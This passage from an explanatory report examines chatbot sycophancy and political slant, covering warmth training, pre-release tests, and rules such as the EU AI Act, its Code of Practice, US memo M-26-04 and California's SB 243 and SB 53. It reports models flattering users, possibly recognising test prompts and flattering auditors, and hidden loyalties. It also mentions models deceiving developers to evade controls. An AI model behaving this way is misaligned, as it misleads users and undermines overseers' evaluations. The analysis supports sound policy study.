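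The same technique can create a disposition. Kumar and Chopra added the authority direction to OLMo-3.1 while it answered questions with no source attached, and 58.8% of its correct answers became wrong. Anyone who controls a model's internals could use this technique to make it more deferential. So far, both teams have studied deference in open models, and Chen and colleagues' models were small. Neither team has examined political slant.

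### Warmth and sycophancy

Companies also train models to be agreeable, which can undo other work. In *Nature*, Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2026) found that training a model for warmth can make it less accurate and more sycophantic. Bhattacharjee and colleagues' rubrics, which rewarded values such as supportiveness and empathy, also increased agreement.

This is compatible with the experiments by Cheng and colleagues, in which a friendlier tone made no detectable difference to how far a chatbot influenced people. Those experiments varied the tone of a reply while controlling whether it took the user's side, whereas warmth training can change which side the reply takes. Kind words about a bad business plan do little harm if the reply also says that the plan will lose money.

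OpenAI's list of defaults for its models includes avoiding sycophancy and showing warmth where the context calls for it. A single well-written answer can do both, but the *Nature* finding suggests that training for one can push a model away from the other. A developer who changes a model's personality should therefore repeat the tests for accuracy and flattery, even if nobody meant to change either.

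### Tests that can block a launch

All these methods need a final test, which affects users only if a bad result can delay the release. OpenAI promised something like this for personality problems after it withdrew the GPT-4o update. The Center for AI Safety wants companies to make its measures a standard part of testing before release.

The Center's scores for older models show what such a rule might catch. Suppose a company may not release a model that does worse than its predecessor on both measures:

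| Change of version | Sentiment Consistency | Helpfulness Consistency | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 to GPT-5.1 | 42.6% to 31.9% | 86.8% to 72.3% | Blocked |
| GPT-5.1 to GPT-5.2 | 31.9% to 35.4% | 72.3% to 50.8% | Released |
| Claude Opus 4.6 to 4.7 | 34.2% to 39.3% | 62.5% to 64.3% | Released |
| Grok 4.2 to Grok 4.3 | 37.4% to 25.2% | 82.7% to 71.5% | Blocked |

The rule is invented and has a weakness, since GPT-5.2, in the second row, passes despite a large loss of helpfulness. But the figures show that newer models are not reliably more even-handed, so a company that tested only one version would learn little about the next.

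A company could also pass by choosing prompt wording that scores well. Grok 4.1 Fast's Sentiment Consistency was 71.0% when the prompt began "Argue that" and 18.0% when it began "Tell me how". Claude Opus 4.7's Helpfulness Consistency ranged from 38.4% to 89.6% across the five wordings. These gaps are larger than most of the differences between models, so a company should settle the wording and the pass mark before it sees any results. It should also test the finished product, because the even-handedness instructions alone changed both of Opus 4.7's scores by more than ten points.

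Models may behave differently when a prompt looks like a test. Kumar and Chopra avoided multiple-choice questions partly because a model might recognise the benchmark format. A request to argue that Ronald Reagan is bad also looks more like an exam question than anything the voter would type. *Political Bias Audits of LLMs Capture Sycophancy to the Inferred Auditor* suggests that the model may also be flattering the presumed tester. Published test questions can also end up in later models' training data. A company could reduce these problems by keeping some pairs secret and writing them like real users' messages, though secrecy makes it harder for outsiders to check the results.

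### When users prefer flattery

Reducing flattery may make a company's product less popular, since participants in Cheng and colleagues' experiments preferred flattering replies. If real users share that preference, they would rate a less flattering model lower in an A/B test, and a company that relied on such tests would reject the improvement.

OpenAI says it intends to optimise responses for users' benefit, not for revenue or for time on its site that doesn't benefit them. The promise is useful, but outsiders can't check it because they can't see the reward signals. OpenAI could also keep the promise and still produce a flattering model, because flattery can come from raters who mildly prefer agreement, or from preference data like OLMo 3's, without anyone trying to raise revenue.

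Competition may not help either. In the *Model Spec*, OpenAI says it gives operators broad freedom because it trusts that those who restrict users too much will lose out in an open market. That may work for restrictions, which annoy users, but the same market could reward an operator who adds more flattery, because users enjoy it.

Slant puts different pressure on a company than flattery does. A balanced chatbot need not be unpopular, since Stray found that some answers satisfy both sides. Large customers can also ask for evidence of balance, for instance by making bias tests a condition of a government contract. A person in the voter's position has no such leverage over a chatbot that flatters her, and she may not want to use it even if she had it.

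## Laws that address model dispositions, and who decides what counts as slant

Besides demanding balance in the AI they buy, governments can pass laws that require a company to change its model, whatever its users prefer. Whether such a law covers the voter's lopsided answer depends first on what triggers it. A law that applies only when a user means harm would miss that answer, just as misuse safeguards do. A law that applies when a developer or operator means to distort people's views would cover the motorists' lobby with its secret system prompt, but not a slant that nobody chose. A law based on the model's effect on people could cover both, and the European Union has one.

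### The EU's ban on manipulative AI

Article 5(1)(a) of the EU's AI Act has applied since February 2025. The European Commission's *Commission Guidelines on prohibited artificial intelligence practices* (2025) break it into four conditions, all of which a case must meet:

1. Somebody places an AI system on the EU market, puts it into service or uses it.
2. The system uses subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques.
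3. The techniques have "the objective, or the effect" of materially distorting people's behaviour. They must appreciably impair people's ability to make an informed decision, so that they decide something they would not otherwise have decided.
4. The result causes significant harm or is reasonably likely to.

In the Commission's view, the ban covers a system that manipulates people even if no human intended it to, despite the word "purposefully". The system may have learned to manipulate from examples in its training data or by gaming the human feedback used to train it. The second route resembles how raters' mild preference for agreement can turn into sycophancy. Either the intent to distort behaviour or the effect alone is enough to meet the third condition.

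Developers have a defence. The Commission does not count incidental manipulation if the developer took suitable precautions against any significant harm that was reasonably likely. It expects those precautions before release, and its examples include safe design, technical safeguards and user controls. A company that released a flattering model without testing for flattery might struggle to show that it had taken them.

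One of the Commission's examples is a well-being chatbot that encourages people to exercise excessively without rest or water. The ban applies if some users could reasonably be expected to follow the advice and have a heart attack, even though the provider wanted to make them healthier. ChatGPT's praise for the user who stopped taking medication is similar.

The voter's case is weaker because every statement she read was true, but accuracy alone might not be a defence. The Commission looks to EU consumer law, under which the EU's highest court has held that accurate information can mislead if its presentation distorts a consumer's decision. The Commission also lists elections, health and education among the sensitive contexts in which even accidental falsehoods deserve less leniency.

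Harm is the bigger obstacle. The main types that count are physical, psychological, financial and economic, and a "no" vote is none of these. The Commission does weigh the number of people affected, cumulative effects and how long the harm lasts, and it allows that short-lived effects may matter if they occur often. But it also wants the effect on each individual to be significant. Two of the invented examples used earlier show what difference this makes:

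| Effect of flattery on 500 million users in a year | Harm to each person affected | Total | Significant harm under Article 5? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone loses a dollar a week | $52 | $26 billion | Probably not |
| One user in a million gives up a necessary medicine and dies | Death | 500 deaths | Yes |

The 500 deaths do not meet a test that counts only the largest single incident, but they meet this test because each death is significant. Small losses and small shifts of opinion meet neither test.

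An authority would also need to show a plausible causal link between the chatbot's technique, the distorted decision and the harm. Researchers have not measured the average effect on opinion of slant that nobody instructed, so an authority would lack that evidence. The Commission wants the ban read narrowly because fines can reach €35 million or 7% of a company's worldwide turnover. Its guidelines don't bind the courts, which could read the ban more broadly or even more narrowly.

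Anyone can complain to the authorities. According to *EU's landmark AI Act imposes sweeping controls on tech giants* (The Brussels Times), the Commission's AI Office handles chatbots whose provider also built the underlying model, while national authorities handle most others. A complaint about ChatGPT would go to the AI Office, and one about the lobby's chatbot would go to a national authority. The voter is unlikely to complain to either, since she doesn't know what the chatbot left out of its answer.

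### The Code of Practice

The AI Act also obliges developers of the most advanced general-purpose models to assess and reduce "systemic risks". They can show compliance by following a voluntary code. Its safety chapter is set out in *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* by Samwald, Bengio and colleagues (2025), who chaired the expert groups that drafted it. According to the European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, the signatories include Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI. xAI signed only the safety chapter, and neither Meta nor DeepSeek is on the Commission's list.

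Signatories agree to evaluate a model's propensities as well as its capabilities. The propensities that may be sources of systemic risk include tendencies to manipulate or deceive, produce misinformation, obscure where information came from, and discriminate. The list does not mention flattery or political slant, but it gives only examples.

Every signatory must assess four risks: harmful manipulation, weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control. Samwald and colleagues define harmful manipulation as enabling the "strategic distortion of human behaviour or beliefs" by targeting large populations or important decision-makers. They are especially concerned about long conversations and influence that people cannot reasonably detect, which fits the voter's situation well. But "strategic" and "targeting" both imply that a person or the model is pursuing a goal, and her chatbot was only reproducing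 a tendency from its training.

Signatories must also define tiers of danger for these four risks. They must base each tier on what a model can do, and may also include its propensities. A company can therefore comply with tiers that, like Google's threshold, leave out how often a model manipulates people unprompted.

OpenAI's published governance framework sets no tiers for harmful manipulation. This seems inconsistent with the Code, which lets signatories use other criteria only for risks outside a group of four that includes harmful manipulation. OpenAI may have given the AI Office more than it published, since signatories must submit their frameworks to it unredacted.

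Slant could still be covered, because signatories have to consider whether their models create further systemic risks, for instance to public mental health, freedom of information or democratic processes. A company could decide that political slant is one. But the AI Act defines a systemic risk as specific to the capabilities of the most advanced models, and researchers have found sycophancy in models small enough to run on a good home computer, so a company's lawyers could argue that sycophancy doesn't qualify. Others could reply that reach matters too, and that a small open model doesn't have hundreds of millions of users.

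The Code may help the voter more through the information it requires companies to provide. Before release, each signatory sends the AI Office a report that describes the model's training and propensities, the principles it is meant to follow, the topics on which it should refuse requests, and its system prompt. The report includes at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation. An official could use the report to check whether a company's stated principles match the instructions it gives the model, which the voter cannot do.

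Signatories must also give enough independent evaluators free access to the model, in most cases including a version with the fewest safeguards. They may not retaliate against evaluators who follow the rules, and can normally delay publication of the findings by no more than 30 business days. These rules help researchers who want to test for slant, provided the company accepts that slant bears on a systemic risk.

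The AI Office chairs a taskforce of signatories, according to the European Commission. At its third meeting, the taskforce discussed how to forecast when models will become more capable and how to identify scenarios of harmful manipulation, as the digital-policy project CADE reports in *PAI Code of Practice meeting addresses AI risk forecasting and harmful manipulation*. At the fourth, on 17 July 2026, the AI Office raised the use of data on how models behave in the real world, according to CADE's *EU GPAI taskforce discusses systemic risks and copyright transparency*. Such data could complement tests before release and could also reveal a modest slant.

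The AI Office has had the power to enforce the rules for general-purpose models since 2 August 2026. It prefers to talk to companies first and use formal powers if that fails, according to CADE's *European Commission clarifies obligations for general-purpose AI models under AI Act*. In November the Commission questioned OpenAI and Anthropic about safety incidents, according to *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026). No enforcement case about flattery or political slant seems to have followed so far.

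### The US government as a customer

The main federal rule in the United States on slant applies to what the government buys. In July 2025 President Trump signed an executive order called "Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government". Russell Vought, director of the Office of Management and Budget, then told agencies how to carry it out in memo M-26-04, *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (Vought, 2025). The memo requires contracts for large language models to address two principles.

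Truth-seeking means that a model answers factual questions truthfully, prioritises accuracy and objectivity, and acknowledges uncertainty. Compliance depends on the model's outputs, so a developer's good intentions do not excuse a failure. Ideological neutrality depends partly on intent. Models must be nonpartisan tools that do not "manipulate responses in favor of ideological dogmas", and developers must not "intentionally encode" partisan judgements unless the user asked for them or can readily see them.

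Suppose an official at the Department of Transportation asks the agency's chatbot about congestion charges and gets the same slanted answer as the voter. If the slant came from a hidden system prompt written by the lobby, the vendor that supplied the chatbot would have broken the neutrality principle. If the official could see the lobby's instructions, the vendor could rely on the exception. If the slant came from web text and raters' preferences, nobody encoded it intentionally, so the agency would have to argue that the answer failed the objectivity test.

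The emphasis on intent could discourage developers from correcting accidental slant. A developer that leaves such a slant alone has encoded nothing on purpose, but correcting it, for instance with consistency training, requires deciding where the middle lies. Somebody who disliked the chosen midpoint could call it an intentionally encoded judgement. Vought probably didn't mean to discourage these corrections, and the truth-seeking principle gives developers a reason to make them.

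Agencies must ask vendors for four things at a minimum:

- an acceptable use policy;
- a model, system or data card, which summarises training, risks and test results;
- resources that help people use the product;
- a way for users to report answers that violate the principles.

The acceptable use policy is a misuse safeguard and doesn't describe how the model answers. A card may include a bias test, but Vought doesn't require one. Agencies may ask for more if they see a need, and he suggests that they might for models that serve the public. At this enhanced level, they can request details of training that affect factual accuracy, system prompts, restrictions on outputs, and the results of bias tests, such as those using politically paired prompts. So agencies don't have to collect the information that could expose the slant in the voter's case.

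Agencies can end a contract if a vendor refuses to correct a violation. They had until 11 March 2026 to update their procurement policies, and the memo lapses after two years unless the budget office extends it. It does not cover national security systems, although Vought encourages agencies to apply it there.

Hickok (2026), in *White House Takes Aim at Biased AI in Government, Leaves Key Gaps*, objects that vendors are left to evaluate themselves. An earlier procurement memo required independent evaluation of AI systems, but M-26-04 does not mention it. Complaints from users usually go to the vendor, which has an interest in ignoring them. Agencies need to amend existing contracts only where practicable, and most of the big developers already had contracts. xAI, for example, signed an 18-month contract in September 2025 to supply Grok for $0.42 per agency.

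Hickok uses Grok as an example of weak enforcement. A coalition that included her organisation, the Center for AI and Digital Policy, told the budget office that Grok had repeated claims of a "white genocide" in South Africa and talking points from Holocaust deniers. The government kept expanding its use of Grok. Hickok is an advocate in this dispute, but her example raises a fair doubt about whether officials will enforce neutrality against a slant they don't mind.

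### Flattery laws and catastrophe laws

Flattery has led to a different set of rules, mostly for chatbots that people treat as companions. California's companion-chatbot law, SB 243, has applied since January 2026. Operators must tell users that they are talking to a machine if a reasonable person might think otherwise, and must have a protocol to prevent content that encourages suicide or self-harm. At least every three hours, they must remind children to take a break. Anyone injured by a violation can sue. These requirements depend on the type of product and on certain dangerous outputs, regardless of what the user or developer intended. The law does not prohibit flattery, so a companion chatbot that tells a lonely man he is right about everything can comply.

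State attorneys general have gone further, though only in a letter that dozens of them sent to the leading AI companies in December 2025. They warned that "sycophantic and delusional outputs" could break existing state laws. They asked for safety tests before release, independent audits that the auditors could publish without a company's approval, and notices to users who had received harmful answers. They were concerned with the models' outputs and the effects of those outputs. A letter cannot create new duties, but attorneys general can sue under consumer protection laws.

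China's rules on human-like AI services took effect on 15 July 2026. The draft that the Cyberspace Administration of China published in December 2025 barred companies from making it a design goal to replace social contact, control users' psychology or encourage dependence. It also barred them from using misleading information or emotional traps to push users into unreasonable decisions. The first ban depends on the developer's intent, but the second could cover what a model does unprompted. The draft also required companies to train on data consistent with "core socialist values", so it would both protect users from manipulation and give the state more influence over what they hear.

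SB 53, California's law on the most advanced models, requires large developers to publish a safety framework and report critical incidents. It focuses on catastrophes, which it defines by much the same single-incident threshold as OpenAI's governance framework. The incident must involve help with weapons of mass destruction, a serious crime or cyberattack by a model without meaningful human oversight, or a model escaping control. The law addresses deception by a model only when the model deceives its developer to evade the developer's controls. It does not cover a model that misleads its users in small ways.

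| Rule | What mainly triggers it | Would it cover the voter's answer? |
|---|---|---|
| EU ban, Article 5(1)(a) | Developer's or operator's intent, or the model's effect | Probably not, because the harm is too small |
| EU Code of Practice | The model's capabilities, with propensities as a source of risk | Only if the company treats slant as a systemic risk |
| US memo M-26-04 | Developer's intent for neutrality, outputs for truthfulness | Perhaps, if a federal agency had bought the chatbot |
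| California's SB 243 | Type of product and dangerous outputs | No |
| Attorneys general's letter | Flattering or delusional outputs | The praise, perhaps, but not the slant |
| China's draft on human-like services | Developer's goals and the model's outputs | Perhaps, if the chatbot counted as human-like |
| California's SB 53 | Size and type of a single incident | No |

Few of these rules depend on a user's bad intent, although the parts about weapons and cyberattacks mostly concern malicious users, so critics who say the law concentrates on misuse are only partly right. Most of the rules do not cover the voter's answer, because the harm is too small or the rules apply to other kinds of product. Extending them to cover it would require officials to judge ordinary political answers.

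### Why neutrality has no agreed baseline

The strongest objection to regulating dispositions is that whoever decides which answers are slanted gains power over what millions of people read. The objection applies even to honest officials, because they still have to choose a standard, and reasonable standards conflict.

Suppose that 70% of the studies on congestion charges find that they reduce traffic, and that 40% of the city's residents support one. Both figures are invented. Three plausible rules for a fair answer then divide its space differently:

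| Rule for a fair answer | Share for the supporters' case |
|---|---|
| Equal space for each side | 50% |
| Space in proportion to the evidence | 70% |
| Space in proportion to public opinion | 40% |

An answer that gives supporters 70% of the space is fair under one rule and slanted under the other two. OpenAI, in its Model Spec, tells its models to consider both the evidence for a view and how widely people accept it, but this doesn't settle what is fair when the two differ. Whether it is fair to charge poorer drivers is a question of values and can't be answered by counting studies.

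Vought does not define "neutral" or "ideological dogmas". The executive order gives diversity, equity and inclusion as its example of a dogma, but he omits it. The order's title also names the political slant it was meant to counter. A later president could keep the principles, change the example and expect different answers from the same models.

The lack of a baseline matters less in extreme cases. The voter's chatbot gave supporters one sentence out of four paragraphs, which is well below 40% and so unfair under all three rules. A regulator could act only on answers that fail every reasonable standard and leave alone those between 40% and 70%. Someone would still have to decide which standards were reasonable, but that gives officials less discretion than choosing one correct answer.

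Flattery is also easier to regulate without taking sides, because if a model's verdict changes with the user's opinion, the model is at fault whichever verdict is right. An investigator can show that the lobby had a hidden agenda using only its instructions and evidence that it concealed them. Unintended slant is harder to judge neutrally, because testers have to compare the model's answers with some idea of balance.

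### Free speech and the power of officials

In the United States, the Constitution limits what a government can do about slant. The Supreme Court said in *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), a case about social media, that a state may not interfere with private speech to advance its own vision of ideological balance. If a chatbot's answers count as its developer's speech, a law requiring balanced answers would probably be unconstitutional. Courts have not settled whether they do. In 2025, a federal judge in a case against Character Technologies declined, at that early stage, to treat its chatbot's output as protected speech.

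A federal agency may choose a chatbot that suits its work. M-26-04 covers those purchases and does not regulate what companies sell to the public. But a company that wants federal contracts may find it cheaper to train one model for everybody. Voters would then be using a model trained to fit the government's idea of neutrality, even though no law required it.

One state official has already shown how the power could work. In July 2025 Andrew Bailey, then Missouri's attorney general, demanded information from Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and Meta after a report that chatbots had ranked Donald Trump last among recent presidents on antisemitism. He suggested that the companies might be deceiving consumers, although ranking presidents is a matter of opinion. A company facing such a demand could protect itself by training its model to refuse these questions or to praise the politician concerned.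 Either change would give the model a new disposition, and people outside the company might not know the reason for it.

Governments may also regard each other's rules as sources of bias. At the enhanced level of M-26-04, an agency can ask a vendor to disclose any changes it made to comply with a foreign government's regulations. A developer that made its model less manipulative to satisfy the EU might have to explain the change to an American official who saw it as censorship.

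Supporters of regulation reply that a handful of unelected companies already have this power, since they decide how their models describe a congestion charge to millions of people. That is a strong argument against leaving the matter entirely to companies, but it doesn't show that officials would do better. A customer who dislikes one company's slant can switch to another, whereas a government can impose its preference on every company at once. That risk makes the EU's high threshold for harm look less like an oversight, because the threshold keeps regulators away from most political conversation.

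### Disclosure, audits and choice

A government can require a company to disclose what it does without telling it what to say. M-26-04 takes a version of this approach in its exception for judgements that users can readily see, and so does the EU Code in requiring a model specification and system prompt to be submitted. Disclosure works best against hidden agendas, since publishing the lobby's instructions would end the secrecy.

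Disclosure works less well against slant from training, because a company cannot disclose a tendency it has not looked for. It could disclose test results instead, but M-26-04 makes this optional. Even then, users may gain little, since participants in the experiment by Fisher and colleagues who noticed a chatbot's bias were no less affected by it. Journalists and rival companies might make better use of the results than voters.

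Disclosure rules can also infringe free speech. In *X Corp. v. Bonta* (2024), a federal appeals court blocked parts of a California law that required social media companies to report how they defined and handled categories such as hate speech and disinformation. Requiring a developer to report how its model performed on a published set of prompts seems legally safer than requiring it to say which of the model's answers are "biased", because the developer would report a measurement and readers would judge the bias themselves.

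Independent audits would address Hickok's complaint that vendors assess their own work. But an auditor still has to choose a baseline, and a choice that seems technical can change the result. In Timoneda's experiment, for example, scoring refusals as neutral made DeepSeek look moderate on abortion. Several auditors with different politics, each publishing its questions and scoring, would be more trustworthy than one official auditor. They could disagree openly, and a slant that all of them found would be hard to dismiss.

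Auditors would probably need access to training data to find the kind of hidden loyalty that Lamerton and Roger studied. The Code gives evaluators wider access than the public has, but only for systemic risks, and that access may not include the training data. Vought tells agencies to avoid demanding sensitive technical details such as a model's weights, the numbers that determine how it behaves. This protects trade secrets but limits what an audit can find.

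The remaining option is to let people choose between models with different outlooks, including openly partisan ones such as Gab's Arya. This requires no official definition of balance and makes it harder for a single government or company to shape everyone's views. Regulators could support choice by making it easy to move chat histories between services, or by requiring chatbots to disclose whose instructions they follow.

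But choice protects people only if they know that chatbots differ. The voter thinks she has received a fair answer, so she has no reason to try another chatbot, which might have the same slant anyway. Someone who enjoys flattery may choose the chatbot that flatters most. A rule that relies on choice therefore still needs auditors or journalists to tell people what they could not learn from their own conversations.
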